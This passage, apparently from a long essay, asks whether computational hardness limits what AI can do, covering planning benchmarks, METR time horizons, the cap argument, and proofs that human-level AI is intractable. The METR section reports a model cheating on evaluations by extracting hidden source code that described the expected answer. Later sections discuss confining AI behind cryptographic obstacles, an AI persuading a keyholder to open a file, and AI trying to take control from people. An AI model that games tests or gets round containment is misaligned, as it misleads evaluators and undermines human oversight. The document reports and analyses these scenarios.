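Gemini 3.1 Pro's results by domain do not follow the difficulty of the search. It solved all 45 Spanner problems, while LAMA solved only 15. In Spanner, a worker walks past single-use spanners on a one-way path and needs enough of them at the end. A planner that ignores what actions undo treats one spanner as enough, whereas a rule such as "pick up every spanner" makes search unnecessary. In Miconic, a lift can deliver passengers one at a time without any search. All three planners solved all 45 problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed nine, probably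 because of long answers or accumulated errors. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make the goal unreachable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

The models can now write long plans. Several valid plans exceeded 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a correct one with 1,729 steps in Miconic. A model that never corrects itself would need to be right about 99.96% of the time at each step to have an even chance of writing a plan that long correctly. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple method of putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks.

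Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they say that classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plans. Their comparison also doesn't account for computing resources. The planners ran on one processor core, typically for seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on disguised problems than on normal ones, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

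### One call and many calls

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models cannot carry out tasks above a certain complexity. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind these models, performs about N² × d operations on an input of N tokens, where d is the number of values that represent each token, so the amount of computation depends on the input's length, not its content. In their example, a small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input. They conclude that a model cannot correctly do a task described in a prompt if the task needs more than N² × d operations. They state as a theorem that a prompt containing a task of complexity n³ or higher, where n is less than N, makes a model "unavoidably hallucinate".

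The proof relies on the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which states that sufficiently more computing time always makes it possible to solve some additional problems. The theorem implies that one pass through a fixed network cannot solve every problem as inputs grow. It does not show that any particular task with a cubic-time algorithm is out of reach, because a faster algorithm may exist, or that the network answers incorrectly on every input.

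Sikka and Sikka's examples show the difference. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications by the usual method, but the prompt has to contain the 2n² numbers in the matrices, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. A list of all strings of k tokens is exponentially long, so no computer could print it quickly. They claim that a model cannot even count the strings, but with a vocabulary of two tokens the count is 2ᵏ.

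The larger problem is that the bound applies to one pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working makes 10,000 passes, and each can use the results of earlier ones. Sikka and Sikka do not think this helps, because a single step may be too complex and models have too few tokens for many tasks. The first objection fails for tasks that divide into small steps, as every ordinary computation does.

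Theorists have proved that transformers can compute more when they write out intermediate steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2021 proof by Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can simulate any computer, but the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, cited in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), shows without this assumption that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate a logic circuit by writing roughly one token per gate. Both results prove that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

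The second objection, about the token budget, does apply to a single response. If a model needed one token for each elementary step, 64,000 tokens would be enough for a task of n³ steps only up to n = 40. Repeated calls remove this limit when software can pass the state from one call to the next, as MAKER did more than a million times. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several models working together can do more than a single model can.

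External tools help even more, since a model can write a short program for a cubic task and have a processor run it, as Lawsen's models did with the Tower of Hanoi. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) tested whether models could translate a planning problem into a formal description for a classical planner to solve. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek did this reasonably well on simple domains, but no Llama model, even with 405 billion parameters, produced a solvable description, and every model scored close to zero on the most complex domain. Since then, the best models have learned to find plans from such descriptions themselves. An agent with tools is still subject to the limits that apply to all programs, but these are far above N² × d.

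Sikka and Sikka also argue that agents cannot reliably check each other's work, because checking is often harder than doing. Their example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes without bounds or other shortcuts. Travelling-salesman solvers use bounds to avoid most of this work. Confirming that a plan reaches its goal is easier still, because a program only has to run the steps in order, as the checker in Corrêa and colleagues' study did.

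### Tasks that take people hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks, records or estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and fits a curve of each model's success rate against that time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January, with a larger set of tasks, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated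 AI capabilities (again)*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later gave an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

These figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them, and that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

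Cheating is another difficulty. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model tried to cheat more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, which let it skip the planning the task was meant to test. The model's measured horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted such attempts that it was hard to interpret.

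By September, METR was evaluating Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks that emphasized difficult long-horizon work, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported on how public models performed in tests relevant to AI research.

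People disagree about whether success on such tests carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons on real research tasks. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

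A model's horizon can grow without better search if the model makes fewer fatal mistakes or learns to notice and repair them. Suppose a model has a constant chance per hour of making a mistake that ruins the task. A 50% horizon of five hours then corresponds to a 13% chance per hour, and one of 12 hours to about 6%, so roughly halving the rate would be enough to explain the increase. On the same assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about four hours.

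Human working time is also a poor measure of problem size in the sense used in complexity theory. A 12-hour software task may consist of many small parts that a programmer can do one after another, while a puzzle that takes a person an hour may need a search whose size doubles with each added piece. METR also uses tasks that people can finish, which makes them closer to typical instances than to the ones constructed in hardness proofs. To see how the difficulty of search limits a model, researchers would have to increase the size of one kind of problem and measure how much computation each correct answer takes. The puzzle experiments do this for small sizes, but METR's tasks differ in kind as well as length.

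## Does the hardness of tasks cap what advanced AI could do?

Several writers have argued that complexity theory limits how far AI can progress. They say that many important tasks become so much harder as they grow that even a far more capable AI would solve only slightly larger ones than people do.

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that an AI could improve itself explosively, because he expects designing better minds to be a hard problem. He compares it to a problem in chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, but computers still cannot find exact solutions of the Schrödinger equation, which governs atoms and molecules, for systems with more than a few electrons.

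Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who can push back that boundary need never worry about finding work. Gwern Branwen quotes the passage in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Keith Adams (2026) makes the most general form of the argument in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab, argues that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligence could do, because intelligence has no technical definition. Hardness does have a precise definition, and a hardness result applies to every possible algorithm. He concludes that hard problems will limit an AI just as they limit people, and uses this to argue against calls to halt AI development.

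Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. Most important tasks are hard in the sense of complexity theory.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only at small sizes.
3. More intelligence or computing power therefore adds only a little to the size an agent can solve.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

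If all five are true, even a very advanced AI would achieve little more than people do. Branwen, who wrote a longer version of the argument in order to rebut it, accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks each of these steps is questionable or false.

### Hard in general and easier in particular

The claim that important tasks are hard comes from theorems about solving every instance of a problem, and often only about solving it exactly. Users rarely need that much, so the theorems don't rule out practical successes like the planner Branwen cites, which solved a formula with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds.

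A lower bound may also apply to a more general task than the one an AI has to do. Any program that sorts a million items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are people's ages, a program can go through the list once, count how many people have each age, and write the ages out in order without comparing any of them.

Sometimes an agent or its designer can change the problem. Branwen gives the example of warehouse robots that are worse than people at finding their way around. The warehouse's owners put lines or barcode tags on the floor, so the robots always know where they are. The tags turn a POMDP into an MDP, which is much easier to solve if the planner can list the states.

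Naam also named protein folding, and some versions of that problem are NP-hard. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. Most natural proteins fold within seconds or minutes, so a physical process solves these instances quickly, and AlphaFold could learn from the many structures that biologists had already measured. The NP-hardness proofs also cover artificial chains that do not occur in nature.

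Complexity classes are still useful evidence. Sorting takes about n log n steps, and that alone is good reason to expect it to be easy. Nobody has found a fast method for simulating quantum systems in general on ordinary computers, which is good reason to expect such simulations to be hard, as chemists do find them. When nobody has tried to solve a problem at scale, its class is a reasonable basis for a first guess about its difficulty. Once people have measured how solvers perform on the instances they care about, those measurements are better evidence. For much of planning, satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, they show solvers doing far better than the class would suggest.

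Myhrvold's examples show that a problem's complexity class can be a poor guide to what AI can do. He described chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes, but perfect play in both is provably intractable as the board grows (for Go, under Japanese rules), so by his reasoning both should have remained hard for computers. Mathematics has since become one of AI's strongest fields. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that its models took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which had stumped mathematicians since the 1930s. Searching for proofs is hard in general, but that did not establish which particular theorems were out of reach.

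Myhrvold may still be right about jobs, though for different reasons. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that he does not expect mass job losses among mathematicians, partly because people will want to understand AI's results and choose which questions it works on.

### What a thousandfold increase in computation buys

More computing power lets an agent solve larger problems, but how much larger depends on how fast the number of steps grows with problem size. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, a thousandfold increase in computation multiplies the solvable size by √1,000, or about 32. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same increase adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10, to the size. The table starts from a budget of a trillion steps.

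| Steps needed for size n | Largest size with 10¹² steps | Largest size with 10¹⁵ steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n² | 1 million | 32 million |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.01ⁿ | 2,776 | 3,471 |
| 1.1ⁿ | 289 | 362 |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |

If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps to solve, extra computation achieves little, as the cap argument claims. Branwen replies that complexity classes ignore constant factors, and that optimised code and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, enough to double the solvable size or increase it tenfold. That is true when the number of steps grows polynomially with n, but when it grows as 2ⁿ, doubling n from 39 to 78 takes about 550 billion times as much computation.

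A better method helps much more. Reducing the number of steps from 2ⁿ to 1.1ⁿ raises the solvable size from 39 to 289 with the same amount of computation. The best known randomised methods for 3-SAT take about 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables even in the worst case, which raises the limit from 39 variables to about 102. If OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, the base for 3-SAT can be made arbitrarily close to 1, although the methods might have enormous constant factors.

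An AI that finds better methods than people do can therefore accomplish far more than its computing power alone would suggest. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Branwen quotes, argues similarly that if P differs from NP, the limit applies to all digital computation and plausibly to human brains, so it doesn't distinguish machines from people. To defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than people have, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

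The same calculation applies to many copies of an AI working together. If a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps, a million agents that divide the search perfectly can raise the largest solvable n by at most about 20. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam looked at experiments with teams of agents and found that extra agents often solve problems faster but add little ability to solve harder ones. He warns that the data are limited and that a better way of dividing the work would change the estimate.

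### Small advantages

The strongest agent may earn a much larger reward than its rivals even if it can solve only slightly larger problems, because in many contests the winner takes most of the prize. Suppose a contest consists of many independent decisions. The stronger side wins each one with probability 0.51, and whoever wins more of them gets the whole prize. The stronger side then gets the prize about 58% of the time with 101 decisions, 74% with 1,001, and 98% with 10,001.

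Branwen uses chess as an example. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The standard formula turns the difference of 476 points into an expected score for Komodo of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

per game. If Komodo won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This treats the expected score as a chance of winning and so ignores draws, which count as half a point, but it shows how repeated play magnifies an advantage.

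Outside direct contests, the effect of better planning depends on what the task is worth. If better planning cuts costs by 1% at a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, profit rises by about a third. The company keeps that gain only until its rivals have the same software. Some tasks also have little room for improvement. The shortest known world tour of 1.9 million cities, for example, is so close to the shortest possible one that a perfect planner could hardly improve on it.

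### Gains that build on earlier gains

Small rewards can grow if an agent reinvests them. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has 59% more money after 50 years. But gains build on each other indefinitely only if each one makes another of similar size possible, and Naam argues that this will not happen with self-improving AI.

In his example, designing a mind is an N² problem, so a mind that is k times as intelligent takes k² times as much work to design. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice the work, so it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 41%. That successor can design one only √1.41 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 19%, and so on. The gains multiply to 2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2, so the AI's intelligence levels off at twice its starting level.

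In an earlier version of the essay, the AI designed a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Branwen objected that the AI could do better by simply copying itself. The revised figures avoid this objection, but they still assume a fixed amount of computing power, which Branwen also criticizes. An AI that earned money or attracted investment could add more. He also points out that progress does not have to continue forever to matter, since it might stop far above human ability.

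Naam's own example of Intel shows that diminishing returns and large consequences can go together. Intel has used tens of thousands of people and huge numbers of processors to design better processors, and this produced steady doubling rather than a sudden takeoff. The Korea Times cites research by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, which found that each doubling of chip density now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip companies could afford the extra researchers, and computers transformed the economy.

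Naam has since replaced the analogy with measurements, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This is closer to the analysis Branwen had asked for, which would link computation to capability and capability to consequences. Naam's argument no longer depends on complexity classes.

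The measurements are in dispute. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a report on Anthropic's internal research in which METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the company's recent acceleration in progress, perhaps about 80%. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because the report used private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability.

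A limit on the size of each task also does not limit how many tasks AI can do. Branwen notes that a country needs millions of children and more than 15 years of training to produce a world-class Go player, while anyone with the files can copy AlphaZero onto another computer. Smith thinks this could cause something like another industrial revolution, even if no single AI becomes much more intelligent than a person.

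In another argument about diminishing returns, Branwen points out that people have about 113 times as many neurons as cats and are hardly 113 times as intelligent on any natural scale, yet they have remade the planet. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, attribute human success more to people's ability to pass on knowledge than to individual intelligence, since the economy has grown about 10,000-fold with brains no better than those of hunter-gatherers. If they are right, the intelligence of a single AI matters less than its ability to gather and share knowledge, and software can share what it has learned by copying files.

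### Where hardness binds any agent

Cryptographers choose problems so that an attacker has to solve a hard instance. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and no known weakness, so an attacker can only try the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A computer that tests 10¹⁸ keys a second needs about 11 trillion years to try them all, and a computer a thousand times faster needs 11 billion. The cipher's users can cancel that thousandfold improvement by adding ten bits to the key, which takes almost no extra computation.

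Adams proposes building obstacles around AI systems out of problems like this. He also thinks hard problems occur often enough in nature to confine an AI without such obstacles. Cryptography is weak evidence for the second claim, because a cipher is secure only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find, whereas NP-hardness guarantees only that some instances of a problem are hard.

The knapsack problem shows the difference. The task is to choose which items to pack in a bag of limited capacity, and it is one of Adams's three examples of NP-complete problems. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a cipher on a version of it. Four years later Adi Shamir found a fast way to break the cipher, because its instances had a hidden structure. The problems that agents meet in ordinary work usually also have structure, which nobody has tried to hide.

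Even a sound cipher protects only against attackers who try to solve the hard problem. Branwen lists other methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including intercepting computers in the post to install hardware bugs, stealing private keys, and planting weaknesses in otherwise secure software. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* expects that some ciphers will resist even a superintelligence, but doubts that this would matter much if the AI could get what it wanted in another way. For Adams's proposal, this means that encryption can stop an AI from reading a file without the key, but not from persuading someone who has the key to open it.

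Barak and Edelman are more hopeful about prevention. They suggest that AI tools could help people write much more software with mathematically proven security, which would remove many of the ways to bypass a cipher.

Hardness also limits an agent when an opponent picks the instance, because the opponent can look for the worst case. The agent may be able to protect itself by making random choices. If Quicksort chooses its pivots at random, no particular list is reliably slow to sort. Where randomness doesn't help, much depends on how hard bad instances are to find. The adversaries that beat KataGo took far less computation to train than KataGo itself.

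A third case is a demand for a provably optimal plan. It is often easy to check that a proposed plan works, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no better plan exists. A delivery company can do without such a proof, but a regulator who requires one may be asking for something no agent can supply.

The lack of short proofs also limits how well people can check the advice of a more capable AI. Barak and Edelman compare an AI that recommends steps to a company and explains how each will improve something measurable, such as market share, with an AI that chooses the company's long-term strategy. The only justification for that strategy may be an exponentially large tree of moves and countermoves, as with a queen sacrifice in chess. They doubt that a board of directors would follow such a strategy on trust.

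### Limits on information

An agent limited by computation has the facts but cannot work out their consequences in time, whereas an agent limited by information lacks facts that no amount of computation can supply. In the tiger game, an agent that has listened once is right about which door hides the tiger 85% of the time, however intelligent it is, and can do better only by listening again.

An opponent can also deliberately withhold information. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability will, on average, win a third of the rounds and lose a third against any opponent. A superintelligence could do no better than a child against this player, even though the best strategy is trivial to compute.

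In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown by a factor of 1,000, it lasts about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it by only another 20 days. The same arithmetic applies to a problem that takes 2ⁿ steps, except that forecasts are limited by measurement accuracy, which a faster computer does not improve.

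Barak and Edelman based their 2022 argument on this kind of unpredictability. They accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science, but argue that its advantage shrinks as plans reach further ahead. A sophisticated weather model forecasts tomorrow much better than a simple rule does, but hardly better for a day many months away. Events in business and politics depend on many people who are hard to predict, so elaborate long-range strategies gain little.

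They therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer, whose work others can test straight away, than as a chief executive, whose strategy may take years to show results. In their view, an AI trying to take control from people would have to compete against people who use other AI systems for short-term tasks, and its skill at long-range planning would not give it a decisive advantage.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the average scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests of cognitive ability.

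| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- |
| Medical doctors | about 1.2 |
| Economists | about 1.0 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | about 0.85 |
| Mayors | about 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | about 0.4 |

If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, companies would recruit their leaders from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The data show that companies also look for other qualities, but not what a leader with far greater ability could achieve, because the differences between human groups are small compared with the possible difference between people and a future AI. Chief executives of larger companies also have higher scores, as one would expect if ability helped.

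Two readers objected in comments below the essay. One pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such strategy fails. The other disputed the line between short-term and long-term work, since scientists also follow plans for years before knowing whether they will succeed, as when Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

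An agent can also reach a distant goal without predicting the distant future. A driver cannot foresee the traffic an hour ahead but arrives anyway by reacting to it. Branwen quotes a remark, usually credited to John von Neumann, about predicting stable processes and controlling unstable ones. Online planners similarly search again after every signal. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore applies best to strategies that nobody can correct along the way, or whose effects take years to become visible.

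The success of language-model agents since 2022 does not settle the question. The tasks they can complete have grown from ones that take people minutes to ones that take many hours, but Barak and Edelman count even designing a bridge as a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before construction. By long-term planning they mean things like choosing a company's strategy for the next decade, which METR's tasks do not measure.

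It is also unclear how much of the apparent randomness in human affairs is real. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith quotes, argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. François Chollet, an AI researcher, similarly thinks that intelligence has an upper bound, although he adds that machines will have other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall.

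Smith replies that a pattern people cannot find may still exist. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human language and made little progress. Neural networks then learned to write fluently from the same kind of text, so the text contained much more usable information than anyone had been able to extract. Smith speculates that economics or turbulence may also have regularities that are too complex for a person to grasp but that AI could learn, though only measurement can show whether they do.

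An agent can sometimes get missing information by running experiments, which moves the limit but takes time and materials. The Korea Times argues that AI is strongest where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding and mathematics, and weaker where results come slowly, as in curing cancer. Its example of a physical bottleneck is the Manhattan Project, which cost almost $2 billion. Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of that, and the plants for producing uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

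## Is building a human-level agent itself intractable?

The cap argument is about how much hard tasks would limit an agent that is already capable. Some writers think the difficulty lies in finding such an agent in the first place. A program can be fast to run and still almost impossible to find, just as a 128-bit key takes an instant to use but trillions of years to guess. If human-level agents are like that, nobody will build one, so the hardness of their tasks matters little.

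### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) give the most formal argument of this kind in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer with an unlimited source of examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance.

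The bar for success is very low. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice is right 1% of the time. When a situation takes 10,000 bits to describe, a program that is right 1.01% of the time can be good enough. The engineer may also fail on most attempts. The examples contain no errors, any learning method is allowed, and a suitable program is certain to exist. That program may run in polynomial time, so all the difficulty lies in finding it.

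The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees random n-bit strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two cases holds. In the first, some fast program of limited length predicts every label. In the second, no program of that length, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard.

A method that could solve the engineer's problem would also solve the puzzle. The solver treats each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour, then runs the method on the examples. The method has a fair chance of returning a program that beats 50% by a small margin if a perfect program exists, and no chance if none does. The solver repeats this many times and tests each result on fresh examples. Detecting a success rate of 50.01% takes about 400 million tests, but the number of tests needed grows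 only polynomially with n. A fast learning method would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every NP problem. Theorists believe this is impossible but have not proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the problem, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

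### Every distribution or just one

The proof needs a learning method that works for every distribution of examples that an efficient program could generate, but human behaviour is only one such distribution. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the reduction therefore fails. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's strings, in which case it would not solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction. The proof does establish that some easily generated distributions are hard to learn, but theorists have known this since the 1980s.

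To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also imply that learning those labels is intractable, yet a neural network learned to predict them well in 2012. It would even imply that learning whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues do distinguish human thought from tasks with fixed rules, such as chess, but their formal definition does not include this distinction.

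*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable mix of tasks equals its score on its worst task. Requiring a good average under every mix therefore means requiring a good score on every task. An agent that scores 99% on 999 tasks and zero on another averages 98.9% if all the tasks are equally likely, but zero if only the failed task comes up. A claim about general intelligence therefore has to specify a mix of tasks.

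One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour is varied enough to include unlearnable parts, since people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including encryption. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be easy if the examples include the written steps. If they leave out a secret key, he argues, nobody can learn to predict the result, but we can conclude little about intelligence from that. He adds that a repaired proof would need an exact definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for learning methods with built-in assumptions that suit the data, as the network that learned ImageNet had. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

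The dispute remains open. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) lists his reply as published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. In a later article about mistaking AI systems for minds or theories, van Rooij and Guest still describe these systems as decoys that cannot scale.

Even a repaired theorem would show only that a program can't learn to imitate people, and would leave open whether it could match them by other means. AlphaZero, for example, became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games.

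### Training three units

Learning had already succeeded in practice after theorists proved it was hard in general. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with just three units is NP-complete. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Two hidden units receive the n inputs, and the third combines their outputs. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network label every training example correctly.

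Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, that of dividing items into two sides so that no group on a given list falls entirely on one side. With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting item 2 on one side and items 1 and 3 on the other works. The network gets one input per item. It must output yes when every input is off, no when only one input is on, and yes when the inputs for one listed group, and no others, are on. A few extra examples force the third unit to output yes only if both hidden units do.

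Each item then needs at least one hidden unit that rejects it. If the same unit rejected items 1 and 2 separately, their negative weights would add up and it would also reject the pair, which the network must accept. The hidden units therefore divide the items just as the original problem requires. Adding the group {1, 3} makes the task impossible, because two of the three items must share a unit.

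The problem becomes easy again with a third hidden unit, because each hidden unit can reject one item by giving it a weight of −1 and the others +1. Practitioners similarly train networks much larger than the smallest that could fit the data. They also accept a few mistakes, while the theorem is about fitting every example.

The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues still applies when mistakes are accepted, because it covers programs barely better than chance. But training also succeeds because photographs, speech and text have regularities that the examples in hardness proofs lack, and Guerzhoy relies on this point. The success of training shows that the NP-hardness of learning in general is a poor reason to predict that learning from a particular source will fail. It does not refute either theorem or show that all human behaviour is learnable.

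### What evolution had to solve

Humans exist, so some physical process has already produced human-level agents. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post by Squark on the forum LessWrong, tries to reconcile this with the idea that designing one from scratch is intractable. Squark treats design as a search through all programs for one that scores highly on a measure of intelligence, and conjectures that the time needed grows exponentially with the program's length. The post supports this conjecture with analogies to NP-complete problems but does not prove it.

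Evolution had limited resources too, so Squark explains its success as luck. In a large enough universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain observers. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. Squark suggests that the brain combines a "hard" module, which appeared by chance, with an "easy" one that natural selection then improved quickly. Engineers could not reinvent the hard module, but they might copy it from the brain.

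In the comments, one reader objected that octopuses, dolphins and some birds are only distantly related to humans but show considerable intelligence. The selection effect explains luck only among our own ancestors, so the lucky step would have to lie beyond what those animals can do. Another noted that software was already better than people at chess and scheduling but could not match a wolf at recognising objects in a jungle. One would expect the reverse if the step from chimpanzee to human were the hard one. A third pointed out that a few tens of thousands of genes reliably grow a thinking brain in every generation. Whatever evolution found is therefore repeatable, although this also fits Squark's proposal to copy it.

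Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". The post also did not consider the route that developers of language models took, which was to train networks on text that people had written rather than start from nothing or copy the brain. This route is much closer to the learning problem that van Rooij and colleagues defined.

Guerzhoy uses evolution against claims of intractability. If producing organisms with human-level language is intractable unless P equals NP, he argues, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, and he finds it more reasonable to doubt that P differs from NP. But we need not accept either conclusion, because evolution solved only one instance of the design problem, which may have been fairly easy even if the general problem is NP-hard.

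Evolution produced humans, so a human-level agent is physically possible. Unless luck played a very large part, this also shows that about four billion years of trial and error on one planet is enough to find one. Engineers have far less time, but they can use methods that evolution lacked, including learning from what people have written.

### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human-level AI is impossible for reasons unrelated to complexity classes. They hold that computers run mathematical models and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, so even a proof that P equals NP would not help.

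Landgrebe and Smith regard people and their surroundings as complex systems, which keep evolving, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states. Such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over one long history can differ from the average over many possible histories. To illustrate this, they borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, so $100 becomes about $13,150 on average after 100 rounds. But a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses is left with about 52 cents.

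Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning through the usual guarantee for a trained model, which covers only new data from the same distribution as the training data. If the world keeps changing, low training error guarantees nothing about later performance. They are right about the guarantee, but a model can perform well without one. Non-ergodicity alone does not prevent modelling either, since a few lines of code can simulate the gamble exactly. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this simple example does not carry over to real complex systems, so their case depends on the separate claim that such systems cannot be adequately modelled. They refer to their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, for much of the support for that claim.

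A common objection is that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but reply that the second premise is an unproved conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and their surroundings, which nobody could measure. Their reply is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but a program can do a person's work without simulating that person's brain, just as AlphaZero plays Go without a model of a player's neurons.

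They also say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. If so, at least one physical system of limited size can cope with a non-ergodic world, and non-ergodicity alone cannot explain why a machine could not.

### Benchmarks as evidence

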